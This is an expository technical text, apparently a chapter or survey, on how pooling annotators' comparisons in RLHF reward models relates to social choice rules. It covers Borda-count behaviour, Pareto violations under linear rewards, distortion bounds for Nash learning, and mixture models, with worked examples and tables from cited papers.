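Virtual democracy keeps a model of every voter, which becomes difficult when thousands of annotators each compare a handful of texts. Developers of language models usually pool the comparisons instead and fit one reward model to all of them. The reward model, r, gives each response to a prompt a single score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

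Each comparison involves two responses to the same prompt. If an annotator chooses response x over response z, her answer adds

$$-\ln F\big(r(x)-r(z)\big) = \ln\big(1+e^{-(r(x)-r(z))}\big)$$

to the Bradley–Terry loss, where F is the logistic function. The sum of these terms is the log-likelihood from the single-person fit with its sign reversed, except that the answers come from everybody and the model has no input for who gave them.

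Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the model, such as her identity or the instructions she followed. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, half of the comparisons record which response is more helpful and honest, and the other half record which is more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted one reward model to each half and one to the whole dataset. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into a harmful response, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

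| Training data | Scores the harmful answer higher | Picks the more helpful answer to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model stays close to the helpfulness model on ordinary prompts but scores the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. This compromise resulted from fitting the model rather than from anyone's decision.

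### Why the fit follows the Borda count

To see what kind of compromise pooling produces, suppose that r can give every alternative any score at all. Let r<sub>a</sub> be the score of alternative a, n<sub>ab</sub> the number of comparisons between a and b, and p<sub>ab</sub> the share of them that a won. At the minimum, the slope of the loss in each r<sub>a</sub> is zero, which means

$$\sum_b n_{ab}\,F(r_a-r_b) = \sum_b n_{ab}\,p_{ab}.$$

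The right side is the number of comparisons that a won, and the left side is the number the model predicts. The fit therefore reproduces each alternative's total wins, but not necessarily its record against any particular opponent.

If every pair comes up equally often, the n<sub>ab</sub> cancel and the right side is a's Borda count, measured in shares of voters. Adding 1/2 to both sides, to count half a win for a against itself, turns the left side into S(r<sub>a</sub>), where S(t) is the sum of F(t − r<sub>b</sub>) over all alternatives b. S is the same increasing function for every alternative, so a higher Borda count means a higher score. Without anyone choosing a voting rule, the pooled model ranks the alternatives by Borda count.

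Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited answers to randomly chosen pairs. They also penalise large scores to keep the estimates finite. This penalty adds another increasing term to the left side, so it does not affect the order.

In the pantry example, the volunteer and the donor rank the pantries A, B, C, D, and the director ranks them B, C, D, A. If each person compares all six pairs once, every pantry appears in nine comparisons.

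| Pantry | Wins out of 9 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| B | 7 | 1.12 |
| A | 6 | 0.68 |
| C | 4 | −0.16 |
| D | 1 | −1.65 |

The fitted model gives B a 61% chance of beating A, although A won two out of three of their comparisons. More data would not correct this, because the model cannot match all six pairs with four scores, and B's perfect record against C and D outweighs its losses to A.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the volunteer answers as though B were her last choice, B and C get five wins each and A comes first with six. She only has to reverse her answers to two questions, B against C and B against D.

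### How the choice of questions changes the result

The Borda result depends on sampling every pair equally often, because the general formula weights each pair by how often it comes up. Suppose the charity asks about A and B k times as often as about any other pair. Subtracting B's equation from A's shows that the two scores are equal at exactly k = 2. B comes first when k is below 2 and A comes first when k is above 2, even though the people, their preferences and the loss stay the same.

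The result also depends on who answers which question. Everyone agrees that B is better than C and C better than D, so only the three comparisons involving A are disputed. If the director answers all three, the pooled answers are the same as if the whole group consisted of directors, whereas if the volunteer answers them, A wins every time. Someone who answers twice as many questions as anyone else also counts as two people. Assigning questions at random prevents the first problem on average. Giving every annotator equal weight prevents the second, but it requires a record of who gave each answer.

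For language models, the Borda result applies separately to the responses to each prompt, since annotators don't compare responses to different prompts. If a prompt has only two responses, the Borda count is just a majority vote. An unrestricted fit would then give no information about any other response.

### Scores that depend on shared features

A useful reward model must score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe a popular design in which a pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numeric features, and a thin final layer calculates a score from them. If the features stay fixed and the final layer is linear, the reward is again a weighted sum, r(x) = θ·x.

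Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, call this setting linear social choice. Each annotator ranks responses by a weighted sum of their features, using her own weights, and the collective ranking must also come from a weighted sum of those features. They tested pooled fits against two standard requirements. Pareto optimality requires the collective ranking to place a above b whenever every annotator does. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences on all pairs form a consistent ranking, the collective ranking must match it.

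The Bradley–Terry loss can violate both. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) say in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the result covers every loss that is convex and never decreases as a mistake gets larger. They found an incorrect value of θ in the original proof, but say a corrected value establishes the same result.

The violation of Pareto optimality occurs only when a linear score has to fit pooled answers. It is surprising because two closely related methods preserve unanimous preferences. Averaging people's weight vectors preserves them because if every θ<sub>i</sub>·d is positive, so is their average. An unrestricted pooled fit also preserves them when pairs come up equally often, because an alternative that everyone ranks above another has a higher Borda count.

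### How a unanimous preference gets reversed

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, describe the construction by Ge and colleagues, which uses two features and two groups of annotators. Suppose the features are how detailed and how warm a response is, relative to a standard response. Two thirds of the annotators like both qualities equally (θ = (1, 1)). The other third dislike detail and don't care about warmth (θ = (−1, 0)).

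| Response | Detail, warmth | Score, majority | Score, minority | Score, pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| b | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.005 |

The two groups disagree about all three pairs among a, b and c, and the more detailed response wins two thirds of the time. An unrestricted fit would space the three scores equally, 0.47 apart. A linear score can match this spacing, so the linear restriction doesn't worsen the fit on these three responses. The gap between a and b equals the weight on detail, so that weight is 0.47. The gap between b and c equals the weight on detail plus the weight on warmth, so the weight on warmth must be zero.

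The construction then adds a near-copy of each response, so every original comparison appears four times and the balance between them barely changes. The copy of c, called c′, is slightly less detailed and slightly warmer. The majority prefers c′ to c because the extra warmth outweighs the lost detail, and the minority prefers it because it is less detailed. But the fitted θ is still almost exactly (0.47, 0), which ranks c′ below c. Pairwise majority consistency requires the majority's ranking, a, b, c′, c, so the fit violates both requirements.

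An unrestricted fit would give c′ its own, slightly higher score. A linear fit can only raise c′ above c by changing θ, which would worsen the fit to the comparisons between a, b and c. The gain would be too small to justify this, because c and c′ are so similar that ranking them correctly by the same small margin would reduce the loss on that comparison by less than 1%.

Because the score is linear, the same error occurs for every pair of responses that differs in the same direction, including pairs that are far apart. All the annotators prefer a response at (−1, 2) to c by a full point, but the reward model scores it 0.47 lower than c. The model also scores a response at (1, −2) 0.47 higher than c, although all the annotators dislike it. Training a language model on this reward could therefore push it towards responses that everybody considers worse.

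Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to disagreement among annotators, which limits the length of θ. When annotators disagree about a comparison, a large difference in score fits their answers poorly because it makes the losing side's answers very improbable. In fitting, that limited length goes to directions that come up often or in which the responses differ a lot.

An explicit limit on the length of θ can cause the same failure with only one annotator. Suppose she cares ten times as much about warmth as about detail, but the responses she compares differ greatly in detail and hardly in warmth. If the length of θ is fixed at one, the model puts nearly all the weight on detail and can wrongly predict her choice between two responses that differ only slightly. The usual penalty on squared length can have the same effect if it is strong enough.

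Thousands of annotators rarely agree unanimously, so Pareto optimality rarely applies to them. Hollender and Kraiczy consider it more relevant when developers judge responses by a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and treat each principle as a voter. If one response is better than another on every principle, it should get the higher reward.

### More flexible models and better-spread questions

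Ge and colleagues propose a different rule based on Copeland's. It fills the collective ranking from the top, trying alternatives in order of how many others they beat in majority votes. It accepts an alternative only if some θ can place it in the next position without reversing a unanimous preference. This satisfies both requirements, but it depends on every annotator's ranking coming from a weighted sum. If no θ respects all the unanimous preferences, the rule returns nothing. The unanimity check is also essential because no rule that uses only the results of majority votes can guarantee Pareto optimality with a linear score.

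Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual method of minimising a loss but consider more flexible rewards. They prove that, in the worst case, Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward r is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with suitably bounded weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two.

For polynomials, the proof starts with many alternatives whose order the voters disagree on, and finds the scores that minimize the loss when each alternative can get any score. It then positions the alternatives so that a linear function is the only polynomial of the permitted degree that produces exactly those scores. A more flexible polynomial therefore can't achieve a lower loss. To complete the counterexample, the proof adds a near-copy of one alternative that every voter prefers to the original but the function scores lower. The construction needs d(d + 1)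 + 2 alternatives for degree d, so 4 for a linear score and 112 for degree ten. A flexible model is therefore safer when there are few alternatives, but the number of possible prompts and responses is practically unlimited. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that deeper networks and transformers can fail in the same way.

They also try changing which responses voters compare. Suppose the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. If at least two voters' vectors point in different directions, a linear fit then satisfies Pareto optimality, even for pairs outside the training data. Under these conditions, each voter's part of the loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that voter's vector, and it falls as the angle shrinks. If θ ranked some unanimously preferred direction wrongly, turning θ towards that direction by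 the right amount would reduce its angle to every voter's vector. This would lower the loss, so θ could not have been the minimum.

Lengths are easy to make equal by scaling each difference vector to length one before calculating the loss. This is sometimes necessary, since Hollender and Kraiczy give an example where the fit fails with unequal lengths even though the directions are evenly spread. Covering the directions evenly is harder. It might require giving rare kinds of comparison more weight or collecting new comparisons, and a text representation can have hundreds of dimensions to cover.

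Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss as a direction for research and prove that pairwise majority consistency fails even with ideal data. Dong and colleagues overstate this result when they credit the work with showing that reweighting can enforce both requirements. Xiao and colleagues did meet both requirements in 2025 by weighting the loss according to majority verdicts, as Nasipuri and colleagues report, but only for unrestricted scores.

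Failing pairwise majority consistency may not matter much here. With two groups of voters and questions in every direction, the requirement shares the medians' drawback of forcing the collective model to copy the larger group's vector. A group that grew from 49% to 51% of the voters would go from losing every pair on which the groups disagree to winning them all.

### When no score can fit the answers

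Sometimes the pooled answers form a cycle. Suppose response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 1, each two thirds of the time. To reproduce these figures, each response would need a score ln 2 higher than the next one around the cycle. The differences would then add up to 3 ln 2, but score differences around any cycle must add up to zero. The model's best fit therefore gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

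Dong and colleagues show how the choice of features affects this problem. They measure how much a reward model's loss exceeds that of a model that knows the true pooled share for every pair, and split this excess into two parts. The embedding loss comes from features that fail to distinguish responses people have preferences between. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the features capture but no single score can match. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by exposing more cycles. The same split applies to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

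In the example, features that distinguish all three responses give an embedding loss of zero and an agreement cost of 0.057 per comparison. If the features instead make responses 1 and 3 look identical, response 2 loses to one of them and beats the other, so its average win rate against the pair is 50%, which equal scores fit exactly. The agreement cost falls to zero and the embedding loss rises to 0.057, leaving the total unchanged.

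Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse. In their experiments on joke ratings and sushi rankings, the agreement cost rose with the number of features, and the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number. But if the richer features keep every distinction the coarser ones made, the richer model can always copy the coarser one's scores, so its lowest achievable loss cannot be higher. Any rise in the total must then come from something else, such as too little data or an imperfect fit. The split is more useful as a diagnosis, because it indicates how much of the error better features could remove and how much comes from forcing conflicting preferences into one score.

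### Writing the requirements into the fit

Nasipuri and colleagues impose the requirements directly. They give each alternative a in the data its own adjustment, ε<sub>a</sub>, so that its score becomes θ·x<sub>a</sub> + ε<sub>a</sub>. They then minimize the total adjustment, the sum of all |ε<sub>a</sub>|, while keeping the preferred alternative ahead by at least a small margin η in every unanimous pair and every majority pair. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. If the majority verdicts contain cycles, the method first drops enough verdicts to break them, but never a unanimous one.

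The adjustments are necessary because features can rule out most rankings. If three alternatives have values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, a weighted sum can only rank them in that order or its reverse, which excludes four of the six possible rankings. The adjustments make every ranking possible, so the program always has a solution. Unlike the Copeland-based rule, the program requires no assumption about how annotators form their preferences.

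However, the guarantee covers only the alternatives in the data. A new response has no adjustment, so its score depends on θ alone, which may violate both requirements. A second version of the program also adds a penalty for each pair that θ alone fails to rank correctly by the margin. This usually reduces the number of reversed pairs without eliminating them.

### How often reversals happen in real data

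Nasipuri and colleagues measured reversals in data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project on group deliberation. In each of 2,710 groups, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written about a topic. The researchers used an existing text encoder to turn each statement into 768 features, pooled the rankings of 500 groups, and fitted a single θ. They also ran tests with fewer features, some on only 100 groups. The table shows some of the results for the Bradley–Terry fit and the second linear program, without the adjustments. The majority columns leave out unanimous pairs.

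| Features | Groups | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley–Terry | Linear program | Majority pairs reversed, Bradley–Terry | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 14.9% | 13.7% | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.7% | 5.9% | 29.0% | 17.3% |
| 150 | 500 | 8.3% | 9.3% | 31.4% | 28.2% |
| 500 | 500 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 16.1% |
| 768 | 500 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 22.7% | 1.7% |

Reversed unanimous preferences therefore occur outside constructed examples. They are uncommon with all 768 features. About a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, so 2.2% of them is fewer than 20 reversals. Reversals are more frequent with fewer features, and the linear program doesn't reliably reduce them. In five of the eight tests with fewer features, the Bradley–Terry fit reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the linear program did.

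The linear program's best result, in the last row, probably comes more from having enough weights to fit the answers than from learning preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues describe no test on new comparisons, so the figures measure how well θ reproduces the answers used to fit it. Ranking four statements correctly means getting three neighbouring pairs right, so 500 groups impose 1,500 conditions on 768 weights. That is close to two conditions per weight, the ratio below which a linear model can typically fit even random answers perfectly. The other rows are consistent with this explanation. With one weight for every three conditions, the program reverses 17.3% of majority pairs in 100 groups and 16.1% in 500, which suggests that the ratio of weights to conditions matters more than the amount of data.

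The comparison may also put the Bradley–Terry model at a disadvantage. The researchers limited each of its weights to between −1 and 1 and stopped the search after at most 100 steps. Limiting the weights can cause reversals, as the single-annotator case showed. The linear program had the same limit, but it only needed score differences of 0.00001, so the limit hardly constrained it.

Reversing a unanimous preference is also more serious than reversing a majority preference. A majority of five people can be three against two, and the Borda count sometimes overrules such a majority, so many of the reversed majorities could reflect a defensible choice between voting rules. The unanimous reversals can't be defended this way, because the Borda count and the majority agree on those pairs.

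These figures come from one dataset and from linear scores on fixed features. Dong and colleagues also used real preferences, but they measured losses rather than reversals. None of the three 2026 papers counts reversals in a full-size reward model that learns its features along with its scores, so the rate in the models developers use remains unknown. Measuring it would require having several annotators judge the same pairs and recording who gave each answer.

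## What pooled comparisons cannot reveal about strength and spread of preference

Pooled answers may not reveal whether people disagree or are merely unsure, no matter how many answers are collected. Suppose annotators compare two responses, A and B, and A wins 60% of the time. Everyone might be nearly indifferent and pick A with probability 0.6, or 60% of people might always pick A while the other 40% always pick B. If each person answers only once, both populations produce the same data and therefore the same reward model.

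Asking each person twice separates the two populations. Nearly indifferent people repeat their answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, while people with fixed preferences repeat it 100% of the time. More generally, if p is one person's chance of picking A and P is the average of p over everybody, then

$$\text{share who pick A twice} = P^2 + \text{Var}(p).$$

This share is 0.36 in the first population and 0.60 in the second, so the variances are zero and 0.24.

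The calculation assumes that a person's second answer depends only on her preferences. Someone who remembers the question may repeat her answer to seem consistent, which makes an indifferent population look divided. The kidney studies described earlier reduced this risk by spreading the repeats over ten days.

### Estimating the average from linked answers

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) divides people into types with different scores and examines whether a single model can learn the average score. A pooled fit gets this average wrong because the logistic function F flattens out, so strong preferences are underweighted. Suppose half the annotators score response x two points above response z and the other half score them equally. The average lead is one point. The first half pick x 88% of the time and the second half 50%, so x wins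 69% of the pooled comparisons. A single Bradley–Terry model fits that figure with a lead of only 0.80 points.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank alternatives by average score from anonymous answers, however many it has, once there are two types of people. Their partial remedy uses a better approximation of the pooled share:

$$P \approx F(m) + \tfrac12 F''(m)\,V,$$

where m is the average lead and V is the variance of the lead across people. For a positive m, the second derivative F″ is negative, so disagreement pulls the share back towards 50%. Methods that minimise an average loss can't estimate V consistently from anonymous answers, but pairs of answers from the same person are enough. If S is the share of people who pick x twice, then

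$$V \approx \frac{S - P^2}{F'(m)^2}.$$

The numerator is the variance of p from the previous formula, and the denominator converts it from probabilities to scores. In the example, solving the two equations together gives an average lead of 1.01, very close to the true value.

The two answers can concern different questions. Shirali and colleagues train an additional model to predict a person's answers to two comparisons jointly, then apply it to one comparison entered twice. The data must show that the same person gave both answers, but need not identify that person.

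### When two answers are too few

Two answers per person show how much people differ, but not always which side has the stronger preference. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users are beginners, who score a detailed explanation five points above a brief one, and 80% are experts, who score the brief one half a point higher. Beginners pick the detailed explanation 99% of the time and experts 38% of the time, so the pooled answers split almost exactly 50–50, even though the detailed explanation's average score is 0.6 points higher.

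If everybody answers twice, 31% pick the detailed explanation both times and 31% pick the brief one both times. The figures would be almost the same if 20% of users strongly preferred the brief explanation and 80% slightly preferred the detailed one, although the average preference would then favour the brief one. The correction by Shirali and colleagues doesn't break the tie, because F″ is zero at an even split. A third answer distinguishes the two populations. In the first, 24% pick the detailed explanation all three times and 19% pick the brief one.

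Comparisons that share features can replace some of these repeated questions. In the earlier example of three voters with weights of +4, −1 and −1 on one feature, the pooled winner changes as one option's lead on that feature grows. A single shared weight can't produce that reversal, so one answer per person is enough to show that the voters differ. But if half the voters have a weight of +2 and half have −2, the pooled share is 50% at every lead, as if nobody cared about the feature.

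*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weight vectors when scores are linear and some mild conditions hold. Another result it surveys shows that, under suitable assumptions, asking people to pick the best of three responses identifies almost everything about a population. The paper also mentions response times, which can give information about strength of preference that the choice alone does not.

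This information matters most for goals that are sensitive to inequality, such as the earlier one that subtracts a penalty for spread. Halpern and colleagues report that if each person gives only one answer, a designer can't tell which of two responses is better under such a goal.

### Asking every type of person

Suppose instead that one representative of each type answers every comparison. Shirali and colleagues show that the average score then follows from the cases in which all the representatives agree. If there are k types and type i scores x above z by Δ<sub>i</sub>, the logit formula gives

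$$\frac{P(\text{all pick } x)}{P(\text{all pick } z)} = \prod_i e^{\Delta_i} = e^{k m}.$$

With one beginner and four experts, all five pick the detailed explanation in 2.0% of cases and the brief one in 0.1%, a ratio of about 20 to 1. Dividing the logarithm of this ratio by five gives 0.6, the correct average lead. But the five agree only about 2% of the time, so the method discards the other 98% of the comparisons.

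Shirali and colleagues prove that methods without a reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types, any loss that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. A designer who wants to use all the answers can fit a reward model to each type and average the models, but must then train and store several of them.

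To test the method, Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B on comparisons from three simulated user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Training on unanimous answers raised agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for a directly trained language model. However, the simulation drew new answers to each comparison until all three types agreed, so it discarded no comparisons. With real annotators, the same gain would require many more answers.

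### Putting different people on one scale

The average utility of a response is the mean, over all users, of how much each user values it. Calculating it requires a common scale for different people's utilities, and no number of comparisons can supply one. A person's answers depend on the product of her utility differences and the sharpness of her choices, b:

$$P(x \succ z) = F\big(b\,(u(x) - u(z))\big).$$

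As with the length of θ, her answers can't separate the two.

Work on distortion resolves this ambiguity by assumption. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that b is the same for everybody. A utility difference of 0.1 then affects everyone's answers equally, so the consistency of a person's answers measures how much they care.

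The assumption can decide which response counts as better. If b is 5 for all the chatbot's users, the beginners value the detailed explanation at 1 and the experts value the brief one at 0.1, with each group valuing the other explanation at zero. The detailed explanation then has an average utility of 0.20 and the brief one 0.08. But if the experts care just as much as the beginners and answer carelessly, with b = 0.5, they give the same answers as before, and the brief explanation has an average utility of 0.80, compared with 0.20 for the detailed one. Even asking each person a thousand questions would not distinguish the two cases.

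Older work on distortion often fixes the scale by requiring each person's utilities to add up to one. Someone who likes ten responses equally values each at 0.1, while someone who likes only one values it at 1. Alipour and Goyal (2026) note in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that this constraint is a special case of utilities between 0 and 1, so guarantees for the wider range also cover it.

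The zero point of each person's utility scale also has to be assumed, because adding a constant to all her utilities doesn't change her answers. Shirali and colleagues use this fact to argue for averaging. Adding ten points to all of one type's scores can change which type is worst off, but it raises every response's average by the same amount, so the responses stay in the same order. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' scores have this property, and the plain average is the one that counts everyone equally. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also targets average utility. According to that paper, if scores are linear, only the direction of the mean weight vector matters, because lengthening the vector has the same effect on training as weakening the penalty for departing from the starting model.

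But distortion is a ratio of average utilities, so it depends on where zero is set. Average utilities of 0.20 and 0.08 give a ratio of 2.5. If everyone valued every response 0.5 higher, the ratio would fall to about 1.2, even though people would answer every comparison the same way and the absolute loss would still be 0.12.

### What no method can guarantee

A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. The chatbot example comes close to the worst case for b = 5. Suppose there are many brief explanations, all equally good, and one detailed one. The pooled answers then split almost evenly on every pair. Gölz and colleagues adjust the group sizes to make the split exact. With one answer per person, no method can then pick out the detailed explanation except by luck, so a method delivers an average utility of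 about 0.08 when 0.20 was possible.

This happens because the beginners' preference is ten times as strong as the experts' but moves the answers only four times as far from 50%. If the experts' preference becomes weaker still, and their share of the population grows to keep the split even, the ratio approaches

$$\frac{b/4}{F(b)-\tfrac12} = \frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

which is 2.53 at b = 5. The numerator is the slope of the choice curve where two utilities are equal, and the denominator is its total rise as the utility difference grows from 0 to 1.

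Nash learning from human feedback achieves exactly this limit. Instead of fitting scores, it looks for a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses, that no other policy beats on average in pairwise comparisons. If one response beats every other, the policy always gives that response. The proof by Gölz and colleagues uses a bound that holds for any two responses with average utilities U(x) and U(z):

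$$P(x \succ z) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{b}{4}\,U(x) - \big(F(b)-\tfrac12\big)\,U(z).$$

Let x come from the Nash policy and z from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left side is at least zero on average. Rearranging the right side shows that the best policy's average utility is higher than the Nash policy's by at most the factor above.

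A reward model fitted to pooled answers ranks responses by Borda count, as the previous section explained. Gölz and colleagues apply the bound twice to this case, which squares the factor and gives 6.4 at b = 5. Alipour and Goyal prove a better upper bound, which only doubles the factor:

$$b\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

At b = 5 this is about 5.1. Doubling the factor gives a better bound than squaring it only when the factor exceeds 2, which happens above b = 3.8, so the older bound is still better for noisier choices. The table shows the better of the two upper bounds and a lower bound from Gölz and colleagues.

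| Sharpness b | Chance of choosing the best possible response over the worst | Worst case, Nash learning | Worst case, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | between 3.5 and 5.1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | between 8.0 and 10.0 |

Gölz and colleagues consider it plausible that the worst response has a 1% chance of being chosen over the best. This corresponds to b = 4.6 and a guarantee of 2.34 for Nash learning. The lower limit for all methods assumes one answer per person. With more answers per person, a method might beat this limit by using the pattern within each person's answers. Methods that avoid responses that lose to every other one, such as Nash learning and the Borda count, still can't beat it.

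### Why noisy answers help

The guarantees get worse as people choose more consistently, because inconsistent answers are a sign of weak preference. If people never err, a slight preference produces the same answers as a strong one, and the Borda count has no finite guarantee.

The pantry example from the first section shows the effect. If the volunteer, the donor and the director always followed their scores, pantry A would beat pantry B in two thirds of the comparisons. With logit noise, the volunteer and the donor each pick A only 73% of the time, while the director, who scores B five points higher, picks B more than 99% of the time. A wins 49% of the pooled comparisons, so B, which has the higher average score, narrowly beats it.

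Some rules can't use this information. Alipour and Goyal show that the distortion of choosing the response with the most first places can grow exponentially with b, if there are enough responses. For random dictatorship, the distortion can be nearly as large as the number of responses. Copeland's rule has the same upper bound on distortion as the Borda count, even though it ignores the size of each majority.

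### The penalty for leaving the starting model

These bounds apply when training can move the language model to any response. In practice, developers add a penalty for departing from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues study an equivalent limit on the distance between the trained model and the starting model, and compare each method with the best policy within that limit. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under any such limit, but the worst case for a reward model grows exponentially with b.

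The following example adapts their construction to b = 5.

| Response | Utility, 97.5% of users | Utility, 2.5% of users | Average utility | Wins against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.195 | 3.0% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.025 | 3.1% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.975 | – |

Suppose almost all the comparisons in the data involve response c. The reward model then scores response b slightly above response a, because b wins slightly more often against c. This wouldn't matter if training could move the language model to c, which has the highest reward. But if the starting model almost never produces c, the limit on how far training can move the model keeps c rare, and training selects b over a, although b has about an eighth of a's average utility. In direct comparisons, users would choose a over b 71% of the time, and Nash learning, which uses those comparisons, would select a.

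The failure depends on a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad the distortion can get when the two match, as they would if annotators compared fresh samples from the starting model.

The choice of pairs can do even more harm. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, a reward model's distortion has no upper limit, whatever the value of b. Gölz and colleagues see this as a risk for Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, because it shows new and high-ranked models more often.

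### How large the loss usually is

These figures describe the worst-case population, and ordinary populations may be much easier to serve. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a stronger guarantee for groups whose members nearly agree. At b = 5, Nash learning loses at most 1.53 times the gap between what people would get on average from their own favourite responses and what they would get on average from the best common policy. If those averages are 0.85 and 0.80, the distortion is at most 1.11. If everyone has the same favourite and training can reach it, the distortion is 1.

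Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion directly. They took ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, treated the rescaled ratings as utilities, and simulated one comparison per person. In a second dataset, a language model playing 16 personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows the distortion for the worst-off of several overlapping groups when simulated people always chose the option they rated higher.

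| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Different policies for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

The theory guarantees nothing when choices contain no noise, but the losses in that case were moderate. On the coffee data, Nash learning did worse for the worst-off group than picking a coffee at random. The tests kept every policy fairly close to choosing each option with equal probability, which limits how much any method can gain or lose. They did not include an ordinary reward model, and they assumed that a given rating means the same thing to everyone.

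A pooled ranking can change if some options come up in comparisons more often than others. Shirali and colleagues calculated how often this could happen across 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The ranking of the answer options could change on 20% of the questions, and the top option on 9%. In half of the affected cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to cause the change.

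One of the questions asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, pooling ranked the third of the four options first, although it was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party. Averaging the groups' scores put "not at all likely" first. But Shirali and colleagues estimated each group's scores from the shares of its members who chose each option, as if everyone in a group had the same preferences and their answers differed only by noise. A group split between two firm opinions would get the same scores as one whose members are all unsure, so the average may be wrong for the same reason as the pooled ranking.

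## Summaries made of several models or a distribution

A single weight vector can't represent a population split into camps, and storing a model of every person raises privacy problems. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest a compromise, which they did not build, that summarises the individual models as a mixture of K models, with K fairly small. Model k has its own weight vector θ<sub>k</sub> and stands for a share π<sub>k</sub> of the population. The mixture predicts that the share of people who choose x over z is

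$$P(x \succ z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,F\big(\theta_k\cdot(x-z)\big).$$

They left open how to fit the mixture and how to aggregate it. Their proof that nearly every voting rule picks the highest-scoring alternative covers only a single model, and they feared that aggregating a mixture might take much more computing. The Borda count does not, because an alternative's expected Borda score is the sum of its predicted shares against each of the others. Computing these scores for ten alternatives and five groups takes only a few hundred evaluations of F.

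### One round with six volunteers

The usual method for fitting a mixture alternates between two steps. The first assigns each person to the group whose model makes that person's answers most probable, and the second refits each group's model to its members' pooled answers. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to fit several reward models to one set of comparisons.

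In an invented example, six volunteers each answer ten questions about pairs of pantries whose distances differ by one mile and ten about pairs whose poverty rates differ by ten points. The procedure needs a starting grouping, so the first three volunteers begin in group 1 and the other three in group 2.

| Volunteer | Picks the nearer pantry | Picks the poorer area | Starting group | Probability of her answers, group 1's model relative to group 2's | New group |
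|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 21 times | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2.5 times | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 8.2 times | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 21 times | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 0.005 times | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 0.015 times | 2 |

As in the dispatcher's case, each logit weight is the logarithm of the odds. Group 1 picked the nearer pantry 26 times out of 30 and the poorer area 17 times, which gives weights of (1.87, 0.27). Group 2's weights are (0.69, 1.19). Volunteer 4's answers fit group 1 far better, so she moves to that group. Refitting gives (1.95, 0.20) for group 1, now two thirds of the volunteers, and (0.20, 2.20) for group 2. Nobody moves in the next round, so the procedure stops.

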